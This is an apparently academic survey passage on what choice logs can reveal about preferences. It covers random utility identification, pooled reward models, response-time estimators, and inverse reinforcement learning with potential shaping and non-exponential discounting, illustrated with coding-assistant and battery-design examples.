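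An analyst who believes that choices follow a logit model loses nothing by using the main test to find the preference order, because data from any model with symmetric noise always pass the test in the direction of the true preference. The difficulty is that recorded response times may not reflect deliberation. The time a coding assistant can record between showing a suggestion and receiving a keystroke may be a fair measure, but a programmer who habitually accepts the first suggestion without reading it will produce the fastest choices of all. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that such impulsive responses complicate the picture. A battery team may take two weeks to choose and spend most of that time waiting for a meeting.

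### Which tastes go together

Most logs cover many people. If the log doesn't record who made each choice, it shows only what share of people took each option from each menu. In 1998 the mathematician Peter Fishburn found two populations that can never be distinguished by these shares.

Suppose a coding assistant can offer four versions of a function, a, b, c and d. Only a and b have passed their tests, and only a and c have comments. Every programmer prefers tested code to untested code, but they disagree about comments. The table gives the rankings, best first, in two possible populations.

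| Population | Half the programmers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Second | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

In the first population, half the programmers like comments everywhere and half dislike them everywhere. In the second, half want comments in tested code but not in untested code, and half want the opposite.

In both populations, choices from any menu that contains both a and b split evenly between them, and nobody takes c or d. If a menu contains just one of a and b, everyone takes that one. The only other menu is c and d, where choices also split evenly in both populations. So the two populations have the same choice frequencies on each of the eleven menus with more than one option.

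The difference matters when the assistant adapts to a user. Suppose a programmer has taken a over b, and only c and d are available for the next function. The assistant should offer c, the version with comments, in the first population and d in the second. Anonymous frequencies show that half the programmers like comments in tested code and half like them in untested code, but not whether they are the same programmers.

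Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, explain the coincidence with a criterion that Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978. Two populations give the same frequencies on every menu if and only if, for each option and each set of other options, the same share of people in both populations rank exactly that set above the option. In both populations here, half the programmers rank only a and b above c, and half rank a, b and d above it. The shares also match for the other three versions.

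The ambiguity can be large. In *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026), voters rank four transport policies in the same four ways as the programmers. A quarter of them rank the policies a, b, c, d; another quarter b, a, d, c; three eighths a, b, d, c; and one eighth b, a, c, d. The third group is the suburban commuters. We can move equal numbers of people out of the last two groups and into the first two without changing any choice frequency, until the last group is empty and the commuters make up a quarter of voters. We can also move people the other way, until the first two groups are empty and the commuters make up five eighths. Polls on every possible menu are therefore compatible with any commuter share from a quarter to five eighths.

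Turansick shows that Fishburn's example is essentially the only way frequencies fail to identify a population. In the later paper, Caradonna and Turansick prove that any two indistinguishable populations differ by a series of such swaps, in which two groups that agree on which options belong at the top exchange the lower parts of their rankings. With three or fewer options, no such swap is possible, so frequencies from all menus identify the population. Chambers and Turansick (2024) find that as the number of options grows, a model can guarantee identification only if it excludes nearly all possible rankings in advance.

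Sometimes there is a good reason to exclude certain rankings. Lin reports that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that frequencies identify a population if the options are gambles and everyone maximises expected utility. Lin extends this result to people who are averse to disappointment, but finds that it fails for another modest generalisation of expected utility when there are four or more prizes. No comparable theory tells an analyst which rankings to exclude when the options are code or battery cells.

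A better remedy is to record who made each choice. A few dozen pairs of choices will then distinguish the two populations, if each pair contains one programmer's choice between a and b and the same programmer's choice between c and d.

Even choice frequencies can mislead if the solver tailors its menus to the user. According to *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026), the standard theory assumes that menus are independent of tastes, but platforms often target them using predictions of what each customer will choose. Suppose 60 out of 100 firms prefer design A to design B. The solver correctly predicts this for 40 of them and shows those firms A and C. It shows A and B to the other 60 firms, and only 20 of them choose A. In the log, firms offered A and B chose A only one-third of the time, even though most of the 100 firms prefer it. The paper's method derives bounds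 on the true distribution of preferences, but it needs the frequency of each menu and data from several markets with different customers.

### Three explanations of an even split

In the example with the programmers, each person had a definite ranking, but we can't assume this of the people in an anonymous log. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies logs in which each person chooses once between two outputs and must take one. If half the people take A and half take B, there are three very different explanations.

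| What people are like | One anonymous choice | Same person asked twice | With an option to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | Half take A | Answers differ half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | Half take A | Answers never differ | Nobody abstains |
| Nobody has a preference | Half take A | Answers differ half the time | Everyone abstains |

Their theorem gives the full range of possibilities for any split between A and B. If a choice of A scores +1 and a choice of B scores −1, an anonymous log identifies only the average score, μ. The share of people without a preference, α, can be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|. Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their long-run average scores, and it can be anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ².

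For the 73% rate from the start of this section, μ is 0.46. Everyone might take A with a probability of 73%, or 73% of people might always take A and the rest always take B. Alternatively, 46% might want A, while the other 54% have no preference and take A half the time, which adds the remaining 27 percentage points.

These explanations call for different responses. If people waver, a developer can average their choices. If there are two camps, it makes more sense to give each camp what it wants. If people don't care, the developer might ask them something else or choose based on cost. The two-worlds bound applies here too, so no rule that uses only the anonymous log can reliably choose between these responses.

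Repeated choices by the same people identify τ. With a 73% rate, two people picked at random disagree about 39% of the time. If people who are offered the same menu again also contradict their own earlier choice 39% of the time, none of the disagreement between people is stable, whereas all of it is stable if they never contradict themselves. In general, the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which people contradict themselves is exactly τ/2.

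When choices split evenly, asking people the same question again can't distinguish those who waver from those who don't care, because both contradict themselves half the time. An option to abstain distinguishes these two groups, but it doesn't separate people who waver from camps with firm, opposing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and an option to abstain together identify all three quantities. In their simulations, a rule based on 512 anonymous choices per question picked the right response about as often as chance, and adding only repeats or only abstentions still left two of the situations confused with each other. The simulated data came from the theorem's own assumptions, so the results confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence about people. The proven guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs for a single question, with the true values at least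 0.1 away from the thresholds for action and a 5% chance of error.

Ordinary adoption records will rarely meet the conditions. A solver seldom offers the same person the same menu twice, and when it does, an engineer who remembers the first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would make random wavering look like a firm preference. Adopting nothing isn't quite the right kind of abstention, because a team may find both designs inadequate and still prefer one. A button labelled "either is fine" would be more useful. People with no preference may also pick the first item on the list instead of choosing at random, in which case the anonymous log no longer identifies even μ.

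Linking several answers from the same person can also reveal problems that pooled percentages hide. Since 1971, experimenters have found that people choose the safer of two gambles more often than they put a higher price on it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise and differences between people can produce such a gap even if everyone's preferences are stable, though many took the gap as evidence that people have no stable preferences. The pooled percentages were clearly incompatible with stable preferences in only 12% of 424 experiments where the same people gave both choices and prices.

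When they then linked each person's choices to the same person's prices and assumed that both tastes and noise follow a normal distribution, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of the 84 groups into which they had sorted the data. But O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that a rejection may also mean that an assumption about the noise is false. Asking a team to put a price on each design would therefore give the analyst new information about the team's goals, but the analyst would also have to model a second kind of noise.

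### When a pooled model favours the wrong output

Developers often fit a single reward model to everyone's choices, as if they all came from one Boltzmann-rational person. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows, using an example with two types of people, that this can pick the option that is worse on average.

Suppose that 70% of firms gain 1 unit of utility from choosing A over B, while 30% lose 3 units, perhaps because they would have to build a separate facility for toxic materials. The average effect of choosing A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. With β = 1, firms of the first type choose A 73% of the time and firms of the second type choose it 5% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 53%, so a single reward model fitted to that rate gives A the higher score.

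Making the minority's loss larger hardly changes the result. If they lose 10 units, the average effect of A drops to −2.3, but the pooled rate of choosing A is still above 51%. Once a preference is strong enough, strengthening it barely changes the choices. Firms that lose 3 units already choose B 95% of the time, and a loss of 10 can only raise that to almost 100%.

Aouad and colleagues derive a general version for outputs whose numerical features follow a normal distribution. In this case, the pooled model estimates a weighted average of people's preferences, in which people with firm preferences count least. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of taking the first option. Someone who takes one option 73% of the time on a typical menu gets a weight of about 0.20, while someone who takes it 95% of the time gets about 0.05.

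Choices alone can't show whether the pooled model is wrong in the two-type example. The calculation assumed that β is 1 for everyone. Suppose instead that the minority loses only 1 unit from A but chooses more carefully, with β = 3. It still takes B 95% of the time, so the log looks the same, but the average effect of A is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and the pooled model is right. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that choices depend only on the product of the noise parameter and the utility gap, so they can't identify the average preference when the noise parameter is unknown. For a single person, this only makes the scale of utility arbitrary, but with several people it leaves unknown whose preferences are stronger, even if the log records who made each choice.

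Some people would also object to average utility as the target. A firm in the majority could argue that A should be chosen because most firms want it. Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem that John Harsanyi derived in 1955 from conditions on rational choice and equal treatment. But applying the theorem still requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale.

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which finds scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, rather than matching the percentages. It works when people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the more popular option in each pair then also has the higher average utility. It doesn't help in the two-type example, because the split is lopsided and 53% of the choices go to A.

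The method was tested on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how each would choose between an assistant's answers, based on a real person's replies to about 500 survey questions. The standard pooled model disagreed with the population average on about 12% of the 43,834 pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%, although nothing in the data guaranteed symmetry. A later section covers how much real users differ in their choices between AI outputs.

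### Borda counting and three-way comparisons

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out what a pooled model estimates if not average utility. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. According to both Aouad and colleagues and Echenique and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled model with hidden context ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others.

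Borda counts are awkward for a solver because the ranking depends partly on which weak designs the solver happened to produce along the way. Suppose 60% of firms rank the designs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and the solver offers each pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. B therefore comes first, even though most firms prefer A to B. No firm ranks C first, but if the solver had never offered it, the model would have ranked A above B.

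Two-way choices can also hide which kinds of people are in a population. Suppose that in one population of firms, half rank three designs A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so no number of anonymous two-way choices can distinguish them. If the solver offers all three designs at once, that single menu is enough to distinguish them, because nobody takes B in the first population and nobody takes A in the second.

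Saravanan and colleagues cite Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis for the general result that two-way choices alone usually don't identify hidden differences between people. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend that developers collect comparisons of three or more answers instead. Records from a solver that already offers several designs at a time have an advantage here over the usual training data for language models, which are mostly pairs.

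Three-way comparisons also have limits if the analyst assumes nothing about the form of people's preferences. In Fishburn's example, the two populations would give the same results even if programmers ranked three versions at a time. Given a, c and d, for instance, half the programmers in each population would rank them a, c, d and half a, d, c. To tell the populations apart, the analyst needs a record that links a programmer's taste in tested code to the same programmer's taste in untested code, but no three of the four versions include both the tested pair and the untested pair.

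### Timing anonymous choices

Response times may help with pooled records too, and unlike repeats they don't require anyone to track users. Echenique and colleagues use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological account of quick decisions. In this model, a person keeps a running tally of the evidence about two options, which drifts towards the better option but also moves randomly. They decide when the tally reaches a threshold on either side. The drift is the utility difference, and the threshold measures caution. If we ignore the response times, the model gives exactly the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to twice the threshold.

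Decision times are useful because they keep changing with the strength of a preference after choice rates have almost stopped changing. In the two-type example with β = 1, a minority firm that loses 3 units from A chooses B 95% of the time, and one that loses 10 units chooses B more than 99.99% of the time. These rates are close together, but in the drift-diffusion model the second firm decides three times as fast on average.

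Their estimator converts each choice into a number that counts for A or B, depending on which the person chose. A formula sets the number's size from the response time. One such number is a very poor estimate of one person's preference. But its expected value is exactly that person's utility difference, so the average over many people approaches the population's average difference, even if each person chooses only once and stays anonymous. The formula requires the threshold, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the pattern of the very fastest responses.

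They tested this on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. As a benchmark, they fitted each person's preferences separately and averaged them. They then used anonymous samples of up to 5,000 decisions to try to recover the direction of that average, which describes how people trade off money against delay. At the larger sample sizes, the standard pooled model was off by about 6.5 degrees and the estimator that used response times was off by about 3.6. Both errors are small, so the pooled model was already quite good in this case. The clearer result is that its error stopped shrinking as the samples grew.

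The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which is the same assumption as a common β. This makes it possible to distinguish a strong preference from a careful choice. A cautious firm with a high threshold chooses slowly and reliably, and if thresholds differ, estimates of how much such firms care may be wrong. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for this case. They also note that the usual datasets of human preferences don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little work.

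## Outputs adopted as steps towards something else

So far we have treated each adoption as a single choice, in which the team picks a design from a menu and nothing follows. But people usually adopt an output as one step in a longer plan. A programmer accepts a function because the next release needs it, and a van maker chooses a cell because it wants to build a van. Their choices reflect what they get from the output and what they expect it to lead to. We can't tell from a single adoption how much each contributed, but we might be able to from a record of many steps.

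Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave computer scientists the standard version of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The problem is to find the reward function that someone's behaviour maximises in a task with many steps. Economists had already worked on nearly the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

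Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two standard models of step-by-step choice are equivalent. Economists add a random component to the utility of each option at every step, as in the random utility model. Computer scientists assume that the chooser earns a small bonus for acting unpredictably. If the random component has the usual distribution, both assumptions lead to a Boltzmann formula at every step, so no record of actions can distinguish them. Results about identification proved in one field therefore hold in the other.

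### States, transitions and discounting

Both fields describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the person is in some *state*, such as "has adopted B but built nothing yet", and takes an action. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward function assigns each step a number that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

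Most people care less about rewards that come later, so the model multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 in the next step is worth 18 now. A perfectly rational planner follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. If γ is 0, only the current step counts, and the model reduces to the single choices in the earlier sections.

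### Why a constant reward always fits

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_π holds the transition probabilities for someone who follows π, and P_a holds them for someone who takes action a everywhere. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by following π. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the person's own choice leads to an outcome at least as good as action a would have.

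Many reward functions usually pass this test, and a constant one always does, just as a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles fits any list of purchases. Cao and colleagues mention another solution of this kind, which rewards people for whatever they did and nothing else. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The result looks sensible, but the behaviour is equally consistent with the other reward functions that pass.

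The constant reward is a limited problem because it explains the team's choices only if people can break ties however they like. A Boltzmann-rational team that was indifferent would choose uniformly at random, so a log in which it takes B 71% of the time rules out indifference. Assuming noisy choice does not resolve the next ambiguity.

### Wanting the cell or wanting the van

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. They called it *potential shaping*:

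R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The *potential* Φ gives each state a number that we choose, except that it must be 0 for final states. Entering s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the person's reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′). Discounting multiplies the later term by γ, so the two cancel exactly. Over a whole plan only −Φ(start) is left, which is the same for every plan that begins in the same state.

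Suppose a team first adopts B or C, then either builds a van around the cell or shelves it. The discount factor is 0.9. One possible team wants vans and doesn't care about cells, and another is proud of a good cell design.

| Action | Reward for the product team | Reward for the design team |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt B | 0 | 18 |
| Adopt C | 0 | 9 |
| Build a van with B | 20 | 0 |
| Build a van with C | 10 | 0 |
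| Shelve B | 0 | −20 |
| Shelve C | 0 | −10 |

We get the design team's rewards from the product team's by setting Φ to 20 when the team has B, 10 when it has C, and 0 at the start and the end. The reward for adopting B is then 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18, and the reward for building a van with B is 20 + 0 − 20 = 0.

For the product team, adopting B and building the van is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. For the design team, it is worth 18 + 0.9 × 0 = 18. Adopting B and shelving it is worth 0 to the product team and 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 to the design team. The two plans that start with C are worth 9 and 0 to both teams. If the teams are perfectly rational, both adopt B and build the van. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, each adopts B 71% of the time and builds the van in 88% of those cases. We could not tell which team we were watching from any amount of data about these choices.

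This works only if the design team hates shelving its cells. Engineers who enjoyed the design and didn't care what happened next would build the van only half the time. A log of both steps would therefore distinguish them from the product team, but a log that stops at adoption would not.

Cao and colleagues show how much of the reward function a policy leaves undetermined. If there are n states with k actions each, a policy has n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The reward function has n × k numbers, so n are missing, one for each state. They prove that the missing numbers are the values of the states, meaning the total reward the person can expect from each one. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed policy.

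Economists often fill the gap by fixing the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and associates it with Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In the example, assuming that shelving a cell is worth nothing gives us the product team's rewards for the second step, while assuming that building a van is worth nothing gives us the design team's. A convention that looks harmless therefore determines whether we conclude that the team wants vans.

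Cao and colleagues point out that many algorithms based on maximum entropy, a popular approach to inverse reinforcement learning, tacitly assume that the person considers only the current step. Such an algorithm would infer rewards for the product team that are close to the design team's.

### Classes of indistinguishable rewards

Potential shaping is one of several changes to a reward function that can leave the data unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats every kind of data as a function f from reward functions to observations. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f gives the same observations for both. Even with unlimited data, we can identify only the class that contains the true reward function, not which member of the class it is.

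The intended use is also a function, g(R), which gives whatever we want to compute from the reward function, such as the best design to offer next. The data are good enough if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), that is, if all the reward functions in a class lead to the same answer. A solver that only has to help with the next van can treat the product team and the design team alike, because both want B.

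Perfectly optimal behaviour narrows down the possible goals the least. We can assign any value to each state, give the optimal actions just enough reward to reach that value, and give every other action any reward too small to reach it. The van team's behaviour would show that a van with B is better than a van with C, but not by how much. If the van with B is worth 20, the van with C could be worth 1 or 19.99.

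Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines these amounts, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. Apart from potential shaping, the only remaining ambiguity is that reward can be moved between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a cell passes certification half the time. A team that gains 10 from a pass and loses 10 from a failure behaves just like a team with the opposite rewards, because adopting the cell is worth 0 on average to both.

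In a comparison of whole trajectories, someone picks the better of two complete histories, with Boltzmann noise. These comparisons can separate a pass from a failure, because one history can contain the pass and the other the failure. But they still can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, provided that Φ is the same in all starting states. The product team and the design team agree on the total for each complete plan, so they would also give the same answers here.

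If people compare fragments of histories, including single steps and empty fragments, their answers determine the rewards of all steps except those that can't happen. Asked to compare "we adopt B" with "nothing happens", the product team would be indifferent and the design team would strongly prefer B. However, this result assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it, and an engineer who hears "we adopt B" will probably also think of the van that B is a step towards.

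Like the single-choice result, both comparison results depend on the noise having the Boltzmann form. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons of the same fragments leave more uncertainty about the goal, because they reveal only how the fragments rank.

These theorems assume a finite list of states and actions, but the thickness of an electrode can take any value in a range. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of steps. With the unpredictability bonus from Kang's comparison, two reward functions produce the same distribution of behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to events with probability zero. Allowing infinitely many designs therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity between the cell and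 the van or add a new one.

They also cover the common case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as cost and energy density. Some combinations of weights may be impossible to identify, and the true weights don't affect which ones. After n observed histories, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the combinations that the data identify, but it might not shrink at all for the rest.

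Skalse and colleagues find that the leftover ambiguity is harmless for most kinds of data if the aim is to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers at Google learned a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Recommending routes requires knowing that people avoid a hill, but rarely whether they dislike climbing or are worried about their brakes.

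Now suppose the certification rate in the earlier example rises from 50% to 90%. Adopting the cell is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the team that gains from a pass, and −8 to the team that gains from a failure. With stakes of 1,000 instead of 10, it would be worth 800 or −800. All four possibilities fit the old data equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward function that fits the old data can imply any expected reward in the new one.

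That theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, this particular freedom disappears. Economists regularly impose restrictions that allow them to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, with little variation over time. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict the effects of lower ones. Their predictions rely heavily on the structure of the model because there are so few observations of low taxes.

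### Watching people in different circumstances

If one environment doesn't settle what someone values, we can observe them in several. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a grid in which someone always walks to square x by the shortest route, passing through y where possible. The person may value only x, or may also value y a little. We can find out which by moving the walls. In one of Amin and Singh's layouts, the person goes to y instead of x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

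According to Amin and Singh, no experiment can rule out that a perfectly rational person has a constant reward, or reveal the units or zero point of that person's reward. They regard this as a matter of representation, like pricing a van in dollars or cents. An experimenter with full control over where each action leads can settle everything else.

The method first gives the person pairs of states and lets them stay in one forever or move to the other. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find the point at which the person switches. For a hundred states and an error of at most 1% of the gap between best and worst, the method takes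 about twenty environments.

Nobody has that much control over an engineering firm, but Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only choose from a limited set of environments. They show that picking the most informative environment each time comes close to the best possible strategy. They tested this in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single environment, even the best of many settings they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

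What we can learn about a goal depends on which environments we observe, as well as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in one grid doesn't rule out rewards that fail in the other, while feedback in the more informative grid yields a reward that works in both.

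Cao and colleagues need only two environments, and the experimenter doesn't have to design them. For example, two people could have the same reward function but different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor and the transition probabilities, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in one environment will usually affect it in the other.

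In the battery example, suppose we also observe a less patient team with γ = 0.5. If it has the product team's rewards, adopting B is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and adopting C is worth 5, so with β = 0.1 it takes B 62% of the time. If it has the design team's rewards, adopting B is still worth 18 and C is still worth 9, so it takes B 71% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it would take B 71% of the time under either set of rewards.

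The theorem requires the two environments to be *value-distinguishing*, which means that no change to the reward counts as potential shaping in both, except adding a constant. In symbols, if two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, then at least one of them must be constant. Here E and Ẽ are averages over the next state in the two environments, and γ and γ̃ are the discount factors. If the condition holds and any reward function fits both people's behaviour, the data identify it up to a constant. There is one equation for each pair of state and action but only two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds if actions have sufficiently varied effects. It can still fail. In the battery example, a bonus that the team receives in the second step whatever it does would leave no trace at any discount factor. And if the environments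 are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can turn into large errors in the reward.

Different transition probabilities help only if we restrict what the reward can depend on. Suppose that in another division, half of all projects end right after adoption. With γ back at 0.9, adopting B is worth 9 to the product team and adopting C 4.5, so the team adopts B 61% of the time. A design team that gets its 18 or 9 at the moment of adoption still adopts B 71% of the time. But if the design team gets this reward only when the project goes ahead, B is worth 9 on average and C 4.5, and the design team behaves like the product team in both divisions. Cao and colleagues exclude this case by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, and Amin and Singh by letting it depend only on the state.

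A deadline can make it possible to tell the two teams' goals apart without a second environment. With only one step left, there is no time to build a van, so the product team has no reason to prefer B to C and takes each half the time. The design team still takes B 71% of the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2021, analyses deterministic problems with a fixed horizon, and Cao and colleagues extend the result to problems involving chance. The result requires that rewards stay the same over time, that every state is reachable, and that the available actions lead to sufficiently varied histories. A team that can also wait before choosing a cell meets these conditions if its deadline is at least three steps away.

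The theorem also requires us to know how people value the state they are in when time runs out. Design engineers who would be miserable to reach the deadline with an unused cell would, like the product team, see no point in adopting one at the last minute.

Observing several people in the same environment can also narrow down the possible reward functions, even if none of the people behaves optimally. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and adding a person never brings any back. With enough coverage, the method can recover the reward functions that fit an optimal person without observing one. However, someone has to supply the limits, and no limit rules out a constant reward function.

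### People who change their minds about the future

The discounting so far has been exponential, meaning each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Psychologists find that *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), usually describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study what behaviour can reveal about people's goals in this case.

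They use the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a value of −1, exercising in the next step has a value of −16, and the benefits in the step after that have a value of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the person would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

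How people respond to this depends on how well they know themselves. Skalse and Abate call someone *resolute* if they stick to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naïve* person buys it expecting to exercise but then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys it. The resolute person and the naïve one have the same purchase record, much as a log of adopted test suites is the same whether or not anybody ran the tests.

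For naïve and sophisticated people with Boltzmann noise, Skalse and Abate show that behaviour identifies the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This ambiguity is now a problem even if the environment stays the same. Suppose we want to know what these people would do if they discounted exponentially, perhaps because we think they would want to on reflection. In almost any environment where every plan eventually ends, and for almost any exponential rate, another reward function fits their behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies. This is true even if we know exactly how they discount. The terms that potential shaping adds to the reward cancel under the discounting that produced the behaviour, but not under the discounting we want to use instead.

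It is also unclear which policy we should look for. The person judges one policy best at the start and another at the gym door, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either judgement.

### Does an adoption record contain enough variation?

An adoption record usually contains less information than any of these theorems require. In Kang's setting, each entry includes the next state, but a solver's log often ends when an output is adopted. Some developers could fill this gap. For example, a coding assistant with access to a project's history could check whether an accepted function was still in use six months later. Battery makers are less likely to send the solver's developer a list of the cells they shelved.

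Ordinary logs probably contain some useful variation, because projects have deadlines, some divisions cancel more of their projects than others, and regulations change. But the analyst has to know that the goal stayed the same, and this depends on how they describe it. For example, the subsidised van maker from the first section switches from B to A when the subsidy for cheap cells ends. Its goal has changed if we describe it in terms of cells, and we can't combine the data from before and after, but if we describe it in terms of profit, only the route from cells to profit has changed. We can't tell from the log which description to use.

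The solver could also create variation, but only in what it offers. For example, it could offer B with and without finished drawings for the battery pack. With the drawings, the team could build the van in the same step, so the van would be worth 20 to the product team instead of 18. A design team that cares only about the cell would get 18 from either version. If β is 0.1, the product team would pick the version with drawings 55% of the time and the design team 50%. Telling these rates apart would take several hundred entries, and the design team would have to place no value on the drawings themselves.

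All the results in this section also assume that we know how people turn rewards into actions, including whether they are optimal or Boltzmann-rational and how they discount future rewards. A later section drops that assumption. Even under it, a solver that models only battery chemistry lacks the transition probabilities these methods need. It would have to learn facts about the firm, such as how often an adopted cell becomes a van and how often a van finds a buyer. And since people plan with the probabilities they believe in, the solver would need to know what the team expected to happen, which may differ from what usually happens.

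## Mistaken beliefs and unnoticed options

When a team adopts a cell, it acts on beliefs about the cell that may be wrong. Suppose a new design would bring a team a sure benefit of 2, but also a loss of L if the cell proved toxic. The team thinks the cell will prove toxic with probability p, and turning the design down is worth 0. Adopting has an expected value of 2 − pL, so a team that maximises expected value adopts whenever pL is below 2.

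A *sensitive* team thinks toxicity is unlikely but would be disastrous (p = 0.1, L = 10). A *pessimistic* team thinks toxicity is as likely as not but wouldn't matter much (p = 0.5, L = 2). Since pL is 1 for both, both teams adopt. Noise in their choices doesn't distinguish them, because with β = 1 each would adopt 73% of the time. Varying the sure benefit doesn't help either, since both teams adopt whenever it is above 1. If the real chance of toxicity is 10%, the pessimistic team greatly overestimates it, and an analyst who assumed that team's beliefs were accurate would wrongly conclude that it considers toxicity as bad as the sensitive team does.

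A different kind of option, such as a reliable toxicity test offered by the solver before adoption, can distinguish these two teams. With the test, the sensitive team would adopt only harmless cells and expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 1, so it would give up as much as 0.8 in value to get the test. The pessimistic team would give up nothing for the test, because it breaks even on a toxic cell. This works only because we assumed that both teams value a harmless cell at 2.

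### Rescaling utilities state by state

Economists call each way the world might turn out a *state*. In the last section, the word meant a step of a plan. Utility is *state-dependent* if the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. If we allow this, we can give the pessimistic team utilities that make it always choose as the sensitive team does.

| Team | Chance of harmless | Value of adopting if harmless | Chance of toxic | Value of adopting if toxic |
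|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | −8 |
| Pessimistic, rescaled | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 | −1.6 |

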